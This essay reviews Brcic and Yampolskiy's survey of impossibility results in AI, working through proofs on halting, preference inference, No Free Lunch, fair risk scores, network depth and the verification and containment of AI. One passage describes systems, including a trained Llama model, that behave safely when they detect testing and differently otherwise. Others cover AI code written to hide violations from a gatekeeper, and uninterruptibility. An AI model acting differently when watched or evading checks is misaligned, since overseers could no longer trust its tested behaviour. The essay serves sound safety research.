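# Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results in AI

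## What is the survey, and what does it mean by "impossible"?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2023) is a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy of things that artificial intelligence systems, or the people overseeing them, cannot do. It collects more than forty theorems and conjectures from logic, computer science, control theory, economics and moral philosophy, sorts them by what makes each thing impossible, and adds three new theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy focus on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. They conclude that nobody can perfectly guarantee the safety of a highly capable system, though weaker guarantees may still be possible.

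Mario Brcic is an associate professor in the Department of Applied Computing at the University of Zagreb. His university page lists papers on optimization, explainable AI and AI safety. Yampolskiy is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Louisville. According to UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), he coined the term "AI safety" in 2011 and believes that people cannot indefinitely control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at a wide range of tasks.

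Brcic and Yampolskiy posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 1 September 2021, with one new theorem about the explanations that accompany an AI system's decisions. A second version, in February 2022, added a theorem about agents copied by accident and another about the limits of an agent's self-awareness. The peer-reviewed paper came out online in the journal ACM Computing Surveys on 25 August 2023, in volume 56, issue 1. The issue is dated January 2024, so some bibliographies list the paper as Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024) and others as Brčić and Yampolskiy (2023).

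The preprint and the journal article differ in important places. In the preprint, Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", meaning assurances that the chance of failure lies below a stated number. In the journal article, they replaced that phrase with "Perfection is out of reach, but there is hope for practicality."

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

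An impossibility theorem is a proof that no solution to a stated problem exists under stated assumptions. Suppose a shop wants to stock a single size of shoe that fits every customer. Two of the customers have feet of different lengths, and a rigid shoe fits only one length, so no such size exists. This argument is a complete impossibility proof, but it only rules out a single size for everyone. Each customer can still buy a pair that fits.

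The proof also depends on its assumptions. It doesn't apply if the shoes are elastic or if all the customers wear the same size. It also doesn't affect a shop that will settle for a slightly loose fit for most people, since it only concerns a proper fit for everyone.

Brcic and Yampolskiy define an impossibility theorem broadly enough to include both claims that something fails in every case and weaker claims that no single method works for every case. Two of their opening examples show the difference. Fermat's Last Theorem is the first kind, since it says that for any whole-number exponent n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Alan Turing's result about computer programs is the second kind. No single procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, but this is compatible with each program having some method that gives the right answer.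 Plenty of programs obviously stop, plenty obviously run forever, and a programmer can often prove which.

The survey's results about verifying and containing AI systems have Turing's form, meaning that they rule out only a method that settles the question for all systems. A reader who takes them in Fermat's form will wrongly conclude that nobody could ever prove a particular system safe.

### The definitions

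Brcic and Yampolskiy warn at the start that they will not impose strict formalization. They keep to what they call "lawyerese" so that more people can follow the text. This makes some of their arguments hard to check line by line, because a proof can be no more exact than its terms. They make one technical assumption throughout, that intelligent behavior capable of achieving its goals is computable. This means a program could produce it, so theorems about programs apply to intelligent agents.

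A system, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, is any non-empty part of the universe, and a state is the condition the universe is in. Control of system A over system B means that A can influence B so as to bring about the states A desires. The authors then borrow four kinds of control from an earlier paper of Yampolskiy's:

- Under explicit control, the AI takes a person's expressed desire literally and acts on it.
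- Under implicit control, it first uses common sense to reformulate the request slightly.
- Under aligned control, it also infers what the person intended.
- Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long term, and does that.

The distinction matters later, because the survey's proof that AI is uncontrollable covers explicit control alone.

Safety for a system A means not leaving the states A desires. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat it as a worst-case property. They imagine an ideal adversary looking for any way to push A out of those states, so a single bad possibility is enough to break the guarantee. An outcome is catastrophic if A cannot return from it to the desired states. In the journal version, they allow for degrees of safety by tying each guarantee to a context in which it holds. For instance, a manufacturer might guarantee a brake only on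 dry roads and below a certain speed. A narrower context makes the guarantee weaker but presumably easier to give.

These definitions do not fit together perfectly. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that control is not sufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. That is surely true in the ordinary sense of the words, but they define safety by what A desires, so a dangerous state that A happens to want counts as safe. To make the remark consistent with their definitions, they would need to distinguish what people want now from what they would want on reflection, and the definitions do not do this.

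The survey also defines alignment in an unusual way. AI researchers mostly use the word for an AI system's pursuit of what its developers or users intend. In the survey, a group of systems is aligned when each one gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted in their own interest. This condition comes from the theory of cooperative games, and it counts the AI's benefit as well as the human's. Brcic and Yampolskiy admit that they do not know how to define alignment when people's short-term and long-term values conflict, as when an athlete suffers in training for the sake of a later result, or whether a temporary departure from cooperation should count against alignment.

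### Why collect such results

Researchers can learn that certain designs for a safe AI system will fail without knowing how to build one that works. Brcic and Yampolskiy want to treat the problem as constraint satisfaction, which means listing the conditions any solution must meet, ruling out whatever violates them, and putting off committing to one solution for as long as possible. Each impossibility theorem adds a constraint. For example, a team that hopes to build a tool for certifying every conceivable program can learn that this is impossible and ask instead which restricted kinds of program it could certify.

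Brcic and Yampolskiy point to precedents in other fields. Some physicists hope to restate all of physics in terms of what is possible and what is impossible. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, researchers have proposed automated procedures that prove impossibility theorems and search for new ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy also suggest looking at paradoxes, because a paradox often means that someone has asked for more than a hidden limit allows. Yampolskiy gave UofL News a more practical motive. People might use many tools to control AI, including testing, and he wants to learn how far each is available even in theory.

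Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety is to start from the supposed limits of AI and work inward to present technology, because such research will not have to keep catching up with each new system. That seems right for limits that hold for every possible program. It is less convincing for results whose assumptions depend on how a system is built or trained, since researchers have to check those assumptions again for each new system.

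### Two ways of sorting

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results along two axes, which they describe as independent. The domain axis separates symbolic results, about formal mathematical models, from data results, about systems that learn from observation. They intend this axis for engineers who combine logical and learned components in one system.

The mechanism axis groups results by what causes the impossibility, and behind it lies the survey's unifying idea, capacity disparity. In each class a smaller set of means (proofs, data, computing power) has to cover a larger set of things. One shoe size and many feet make the same pattern. The survey's main table contains 44 named results, which fall into the five classes as follows:

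| Class | Where the shortfall lies | Results | Marked unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite means of proof and computation cannot reach every truth | 14 | 1 |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes yield the same data, so more data cannot separate them | 7 | 0 |
| Induction | A limited stretch of experience fits too many models of the world | 13 | 4 |
| Tradeoffs | No option is best on every criterion at once | 5 | 0 |
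| Intractability | A solution exists in principle but demands too much time, memory or effort | 4 | 1 |
| Deduction and induction together | Any reasoning device is itself part of the universe it reasons about | 1 | 0 |

Two of the 44 names, unlearnability and incomprehensibility, are each listed on two lines, one for each source. The second line for unlearnability is under intractability, so counting lines instead of names gives a total of five for that class.

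Capacity disparity describes deduction and induction well, but it fits tradeoffs more loosely, since no small set has to cover a large one. For Brcic and Yampolskiy, the shortfall in a tradeoff is that no achievable option reaches the ideal point, which has the top score on every criterion. They also treat indistinguishability as a special case of induction in which even unlimited data would not help. They present capacity disparity as an intuition, and they hope the mechanism axis will help people find new impossibility results.

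The two axes, mechanism and domain, are less independent in the table than in the description. The table has 31 results in the data domain, 12 in the symbolic domain and one in both. Every symbolic result belongs to deduction or tradeoffs, so the other three of the five mechanism classes contain only data results. The only data result among the tradeoffs is Brcic and Yampolskiy's own theorem about accidentally copied agents.

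### What counts as proven

According to one column of the table, 38 of the 44 results have a proof and six do not. The legend also has a symbol for proofs that are not rigorous.

Goodhart's law, the best known of the six, is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People have often seen this in schools, hospitals and central banks, but it is an observed regularity, not a theorem. Campbell's law, a similar claim about social indicators, has the same status. So does the anticodifiability thesis, a conjecture in moral philosophy that no written code could match people's moral intuitions in all circumstances. Unsurveyability concerns mathematical proofs too long for a person to take in, and for k-incomprehensibility Brcic and Yampolskiy found "just definitions". Uninterruptibility is the claim that under certain conditions nobody can switch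 off an intelligent agent. Researchers have shown both possibilities and impossibilities, depending on their assumptions, and the general question remains open in the table.

The survey marks 38 results as proven, but the strength of the proofs varies widely. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which are as secure as anything in mathematics, get the same "yes" as the three new theorems, which are marked "proof sketch". Nine of the 38 results carry a remark of this kind. "Uncontrollability of AI" is proven only "under degenerate conditions", meaning an extreme special case in which an order refers to itself and produces a paradox. The impossibility of unambiguous communication is proven "under strict assumptions". The entry on the unpredictability of superhuman AI includes a query about what "superhuman" means.

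In the preprint, Brcic and Yampolskiy marked unexplainability, the claim that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, as unproven. They marked its counterpart, incomprehensibility, the same way. In the journal version they mark both as proven by an "implicit proof sketch", which works only if an explanation is the same thing as a mathematical proof. The table's source for unexplainability is a paper that Yampolskiy published in 2020, before the survey's first version, so the new mark seems to reflect a more generous reading of an old argument. Anyone who cites the survey on this point should check which version they have.

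Eight of the nine remarks concern the survey's three new theorems and five results from Yampolskiy's earlier papers. The ninth concerns the law of requisite variety, a 1950s principle about how much a regulator can control, which the table lists as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed". Brcic and Yampolskiy deserve credit for flagging these qualifications in their own work. The results with the most alarming names, which people are most likely to quote in arguments about superintelligence, therefore have some of the most heavily qualified proofs in the table.

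Brcic and Yampolskiy deliberately left out theorems in mathematics and physics that had no evident connection to AI, and many in machine learning that they thought too narrow. They judged complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, too rich to expand on, and most physical limits on computation too loose or too specific to detail. Some results, such as Jon Kleinberg's impossibility theorem for clustering (sorting data into natural groups), appear in the text but not in the table. They found little research on the limits of human understanding.

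One of the survey's main findings is that certain theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the argument for unpredictability depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out predictions that are occasionally wrong but still precise enough to use. The argument for unexplainability does not specify what to measure an explanation's accuracy against. The proof of uncontrollability, if it works at all, applies equally to explicit control over a human being or over oneself.

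## How does each of the five classes rule something out?

Several of the proofs behind the survey's older results are short enough to follow in full. The five examples below come from the five mechanism classes, and each depends on an assumption that somebody could drop.

### Deduction: the halting problem

The task of telling, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop is known as the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof that no single procedure can do it, which begins by supposing that one can. Call that procedure the decider. A programmer could then write a new program, q, that takes the text of any program p and does the following:

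1. It runs the decider to find out whether p stops when p receives its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, q stops at once.

When q is given its own text, it loops forever if the decider outputs that q stops, and it stops if the decider outputs that q runs forever. The decider is wrong either way, so no correct decider exists.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which usually gets credit for this proof, contains neither the proof nor the word "halt". Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no procedure can tell which machines will keep printing digits. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since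 he built the framework and proved a closely equivalent result.

Brcic and Yampolskiy place the capacity disparity here between two sizes of infinity. Programs are finite texts, so they fit into one endless numbered list. There are too many yes-or-no questions about programs for any such list, so most of them have no program that answers them. The self-referential argument shows that the halting question is one of these.

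The proof applies only to a decider that always answers, is always right and covers every program. It doesn't rule out a tool that may return "don't know" or one that handles only a restricted kind of program. Suppose a program runs without outside input on a machine whose entire state takes up 10 bits. The machine has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. The same method works in principle for any computer with finite memory, but with a billion bits it could take 2 to the power of a billion steps. Limiting memory therefore changes the problem from deductively impossible to intractable.

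### Indistinguishability: what does a person want?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. The person's behavior depends on a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it, and a planner, the procedure (biases included) that turns those values into actions. The machine sees only the actions, and very different combinations of planner and reward function can produce the same ones.

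Suppose Ana chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three explanations:

| Ana's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What Ana really prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
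| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither |

Watching Ana for longer will not show the machine which reward function is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they show that any reward function fits this knowledge when paired with a suitable planner. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

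Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the machine cannot use simplicity to tell an Ana who loves tea from an Ana who hates it and always chooses badly. They also argue that a realistic account of a person, including their biases, would be longer than any of the three in the table, so preferring the simplest explanation would lead the machine to a wrong one. They offer this last step as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language. The survey's "yes" in the proof column is therefore accurate for the ambiguity but not for the conjecture.

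The limit no longer holds if we add an assumption about people that observation alone cannot supply, for instance that they mostly act in line with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People regularly judge one another's preferences and often agree, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions.

The same problem arises when people test AI systems. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioral tests alone cannot identify a system's underlying aims if three conditions hold: the testers observe a finite set of interactions, the system can react to clues that it is being tested, and two possible systems behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. The proof is short because the last condition nearly contains the conclusion, so the interesting question is whether real systems meet the conditions.

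Santos-Grueiro illustrates them with a simulated agent that must get past lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has blue guardrails, but in ordinary use the guardrails appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not, so it looks just as safe in the tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a system, but not how often one arises unintentionally.

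Santos-Grueiro describes his theorem as conditional, not universal, and points to evidence from inside the system as a possible way around this limit, though researchers do not yet know which internal features would show robust alignment. Testers could also remove the clues that let a system distinguish tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the gap between its behavior in the two situations is at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the clues carry about which one it is in. If the clues carry 0.02 bits, the probability of any action can differ by at most 20 percentage points, and if they carry none, it cannot differ.

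### Induction: No Free Lunch

In the induction class, the learner has to predict before it has the data that would determine the answer. This differs from Ana's case, where the machine has all the data and still cannot decide. The best-known induction results are the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready.

Suppose a learner has studied any number of examples and must now answer yes or no for two new cases. There are four possible pairs of correct answers and four possible predictions. The table shows how many answers each prediction gets right:

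| Correct answers | Predict yes, yes | Predict yes, no | Predict no, yes | Predict no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four rows are equally likely, every method, including tossing a coin, averages one right answer out of two. The earlier examples don't help, because they fit all four rows equally well. *Impossibility Results in AI* states the general result that all learning algorithms perform equally when all induction problems are equally likely.

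Now suppose that "yes, yes" has a probability of 40% and each of the other rows 20%. Predicting "yes, yes" then averages 1.2 right answers, and predicting "no, no" averages 0.8. Unequal probabilities don't always favor one prediction, though. If "yes, yes" and "no, no" each have a probability of 40% and the mixed rows 10% each, all four predictions still average one right answer, because each case on its own is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The pattern helps a learner only after it has seen one of the answers, when it can guess the other correctly 80% of the time. The learner therefore needs a regularity that connects what it has seen to what it must predict.

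Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that natural images, sounds and text come from an exponentially tiny fraction of all imaginable data sets, and that neural networks happen to suit that fraction. No Free Lunch is therefore a poor argument that machine learning cannot work, but it does show that anyone who expects a system to perform well on new cases is assuming something about where those cases will come from.

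### Tradeoffs: fair risk scores

Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, take three things that people might want from such scores when defendants belong to two groups:

- Calibration: among people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, and this holds in each group.
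- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that no scoring method, human or automated, can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who reoffend. A method can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of these cases. Meeting the conditions in the second case may mean little, since a court could do so by giving everybody the same score.

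The arithmetic is easier to see with a plain label of high or low risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a formula that links four quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the high-risk label. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with the high-risk label who do reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who do not get the high-risk label.

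A high-risk label can have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and still have different FPRs. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend, and 400 of them get the label. Since 80% of labelled people must be reoffenders, 500 people have the label in all, including 100 who won't reoffend. The FPR is therefore 100 out of 500, or 20%. In the second group, the base rate is 20%. The label goes to 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the other 800 people, so the FPR is 5%. A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

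Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, using data from Broward County. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found it nearly twice as high and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

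A court can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions, but people disagree about which, and mathematics cannot settle the question. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against relying on false positive rates because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest another 500 harmless people from the first group above, all of whom are labeled low risk. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the same 100 people still have the wrong label. On the other side, Chouldechova shows that unequal rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, harmless people in the first group serve an average of 2.4 extra months, against 0.6 in the second.

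### Intractability: multiplying in one layer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the total. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers to any desired accuracy, while a deep network needs only about 4n.

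Four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers. The product can be computed from two squares, since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, and a few neurons can approximate the squares because a smooth curve looks like a parabola near a bend. A deep network multiplies its inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. A network with one hidden layer cannot store these intermediate products. In Lin and colleagues' construction, it uses one neuron for every pattern of plus and minus signs across the inputs, and they prove that fewer neurons would not be enough.

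To multiply 20 inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 neurons, while a deep network needs at most 80. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) proves the bound for deep networks for every number of inputs n. It also describes networks of intermediate depth. With two hidden layers, the first can multiply five groups of four inputs, using 16 neurons for each group, and the second can multiply the five results with 32 more. Adding the second layer therefore reduces the total from 1,048,576 neurons to 112.

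If every input is 0 or 1, a single neuron is enough, because the product is 1 only when the inputs add up to n. The exact count also depends on a smooth activation function. It does not hold for the popular rectified linear unit, which consists of two straight pieces, so a network needs more and more of these units as the permitted error shrinks. Since designers can add layers, the theorem mainly helps explain why deep networks work well.

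### Does the sorting hold up?

The five classes describe different aspects of a result, so a single result can belong to several of them. Deduction mostly describes how the proof works, tradeoffs describe the form of the conclusion, and intractability describes the resource that runs out. Induction and indistinguishability both concern missing information.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a tradeoff between three properties, of which an AI system can have at most two. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if some people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

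The proof, however, is deductive. It uses a system A that judges whether programs always terminate, and a program G that receives a program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. G checks that the record is genuine and that it ends with the verdict that P always terminates. If both are true, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops. When A is accurate, G always terminates, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve G, because G could then be given its own text and the record of that approval, and it would have to return something different from its own output. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always terminates, even though A cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan describe this as a restatement of Gödel's proof.

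The humans' advantage comes from an assumption about A, not from better reasoning, and their proof is only as good as that assumption. The definition of human-level is also so strict that one failure violates it, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system that fails it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also use self-reference to prove a limit on running time. For networks of points of any size T, there are cases where an accurate and trusted system needs nearly T steps to rule out a route between two points, although a human can do so with a short proof. That result would also fit under intractability. Only two of the 44 names in the survey's table fall into two classes: the physical limits of inference, and unlearnability, which has one line under deduction and another under intractability.

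Researchers can use the boundary between induction and indistinguishability to tell whether collecting more data could help. But because Brcic and Yampolskiy treat one as a special case of the other, some results are hard to classify. They put Armstrong and Mindermann's result under indistinguishability and an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards under induction, although Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on the machine's shortfall directly from that theorem. Santos-Grueiro's result could go in either class, because more tests of the same kind would not help but watching the system in ordinary use might.

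Capacity disparity can be stretched to cover the fairness result, since one equation relates four quantities and leaves too few of them free to vary. It is harder to apply to Arrow's theorem. No voting rule that combines individual rankings into a group ranking can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, because those properties contradict one another. Calling this a shortage of acceptable rules would make the idea too broad to explain anything, since every impossibility is a shortage of solutions in that sense.

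One of the 44 names in the table, "Free Lunch in continuous spaces and coevolutionary", refers to proofs that some algorithms do outperform others on certain kinds of problem, so at most 43 of the entries are impossibility results. The entry is still useful because it shows where No Free Lunch stops applying. A column showing where each result stops applying would help engineers more than the class labels do.

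## Can an AI system's safety be verified?

Verifying a system means proving that it meets a written specification. *Impossibility Results in AI* bases its case against verifying AI mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about halting to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behavior, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether the program has that property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it prints the word "yes" for some input. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being less than 100 lines long, which a computer can check by counting the lines.

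Harming people is also something that some programs do and others don't. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that reached a journal in 2021, prove directly that no algorithm can detect it in every program. They take an arbitrary computation and build a program with two steps:

1. Run the computation in isolation, where it cannot affect anything.
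2. If the computation ends, do something harmful.

This program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. An algorithm that could sort all programs into harmful and harmless would therefore determine which computations end, which no algorithm can do. The same construction, with some other behavior in place of the harmful act, proves Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would need an algorithm that can determine whether any given program will cause harm, and no such algorithm can exist. Switching off every program would prevent all harm, and running only programs from an approved list might do so while remaining useful, but neither meets this strict definition because both also stop harmless programs.

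Brcic and Yampolskiy derive two of the impossibility results in their survey from Rice's theorem. The first, uncontainability, means that nobody can recognize a superintelligence's intent early enough to stop it from harming people. The second, unverifiability, is a limit on verifying mathematical proofs, software and the behavior of intelligent agents. The derivation of unverifiability works for software and agents if verification means one method that settles every case. It does not work for mathematical proofs, since a computer can check a fully written-out formal proof line by line. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but that is a different task from checking a proof.

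### Does anyone need to judge every program?

The main objection is that engineers can choose a program they are able to prove safe, rather than having to verify any program they are given. For example, a tic-tac-toe board has nine squares that are each empty, X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A computer can check a tic-tac-toe program's move in every one of them. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the check only has to work for one program.

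Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, would have powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. Restricting it enough to verify it, they say, would make it useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

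The point about language is weak, since programmers use the same languages to write simple programs such as tic-tac-toe. Being able to run any computation also does not necessarily make a system able to perform any action. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, but its engineers try to confine that code so that it cannot read the user's files. A proof that the confinement works would not need to predict what the code computes. The point about the state of the world is stronger, because nobody has a complete description of the world to use in a proof.

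Yampolskiy gave another reply in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). To explain Rice's theorem, he imagined aliens beaming a program to Earth and said people could not tell whether it was friendly by reading its code. Running it would not show that it was safe either, because a program that behaves well for 10 minutes might turn deadly after 11. He granted that critics "correctly argue" that developers design their own code rather than receive it from aliens. But he estimated that perhaps 10% of projects to build human-level AI had a safety team, and concluded that in many ways people are getting arbitrary code.

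Yampolskiy's reply uses "arbitrary" to mean that the developers took little care over safety, whereas in Rice's theorem it means that a method has to work for every possible program. A carelessly written program is still one particular program, and it may be easy to prove that it is safe or to show that it is not.

The reply is more convincing as a practical warning. Developers who never planned for verification will probably build systems that nobody can verify, and machine learning makes this harder because developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules. Such a network usually computes each output in a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem is not the main obstacle to verifying it. An AI agent that runs for weeks, keeps notes and writes its own programs comes closer to the general case that the halting problem covers.

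### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines exactly which judgments are out of reach. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper can study a program for as long as necessary but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check. The answer depends on the rule:

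| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

The gatekeeper can run a program and wait, which will eventually catch any program that breaks the first rule. But a program that has run for a thousand steps without a forbidden action may still perform one on the next step. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when he wrote. The program is short and easy to read, but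 the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify it as safe.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. A gatekeeper who wants quick answers from reading the code must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, he generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer tests did not fix the errors for the rule about secrets. They still rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. These programs published the same endless sequence whatever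 the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so their outputs never matched when the test stopped.

These numbers probably make testing look better than it is. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status he could not establish, which could include programs that misbehave only after a very long time. The programs were also random, whereas a capable AI system might deliberately write code that hides a violation. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare among ordinary programs but certain to arise among programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

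He also proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Linux uses this approach for small programs that extend its core. A verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Rules can also require evidence that a program can supply. "Call the audit function before writing any data" is easier to certify than "never write bad data", because a finite record can show that the call came first.

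In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that verifying general AI poses a trilemma, because no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. He accepts that a verifier could, in principle, check one fixed system in one finite environment, but this can take far too long, as can solving the halting problem for a computer with finite memory. If the verifier has to cover every possible finite environment, whether the system is safe becomes undecidable.

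The Linux verifier avoids the trilemma by giving up completeness, and most engineers would gladly do the same if the programs that passed were good enough for the job. Nobody knows whether highly capable AI systems that passed such a verifier would be good enough.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further, proving that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the next change will preserve safety. He concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, but this does not follow. For example, a program could answer every question with 1 today, 2 tomorrow, 3 the day after, and so on. Its behavior would never stop changing, but it would be easy to prove that it will always answer with a positive whole number. Similarly, a developer could permit only changes that come with a proof that they preserve a given property,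 although this might exclude many useful changes.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) has a similar gap. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that no fixed proof system can establish both that an AI's action complies with a policy and that the record of the action has a complexity above some threshold. He infers that some compliant actions are impossible to certify. But suppose the policy requires a car to stop at least two meters from a pedestrian, and the record contains the distance along with a million digits of sensor noise. A verifier can certify compliance by checking that the recorded distance is at least two meters. It can do this even if it can't prove that the noise has no shorter description, because the policy concerns only the distance.

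### Proofs about software and about the world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach to building AI systems with formal guarantees. It uses a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The specification can set a maximum probability of harm, so the approach does not always require certainty.

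Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms that worry people happen in the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. But they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

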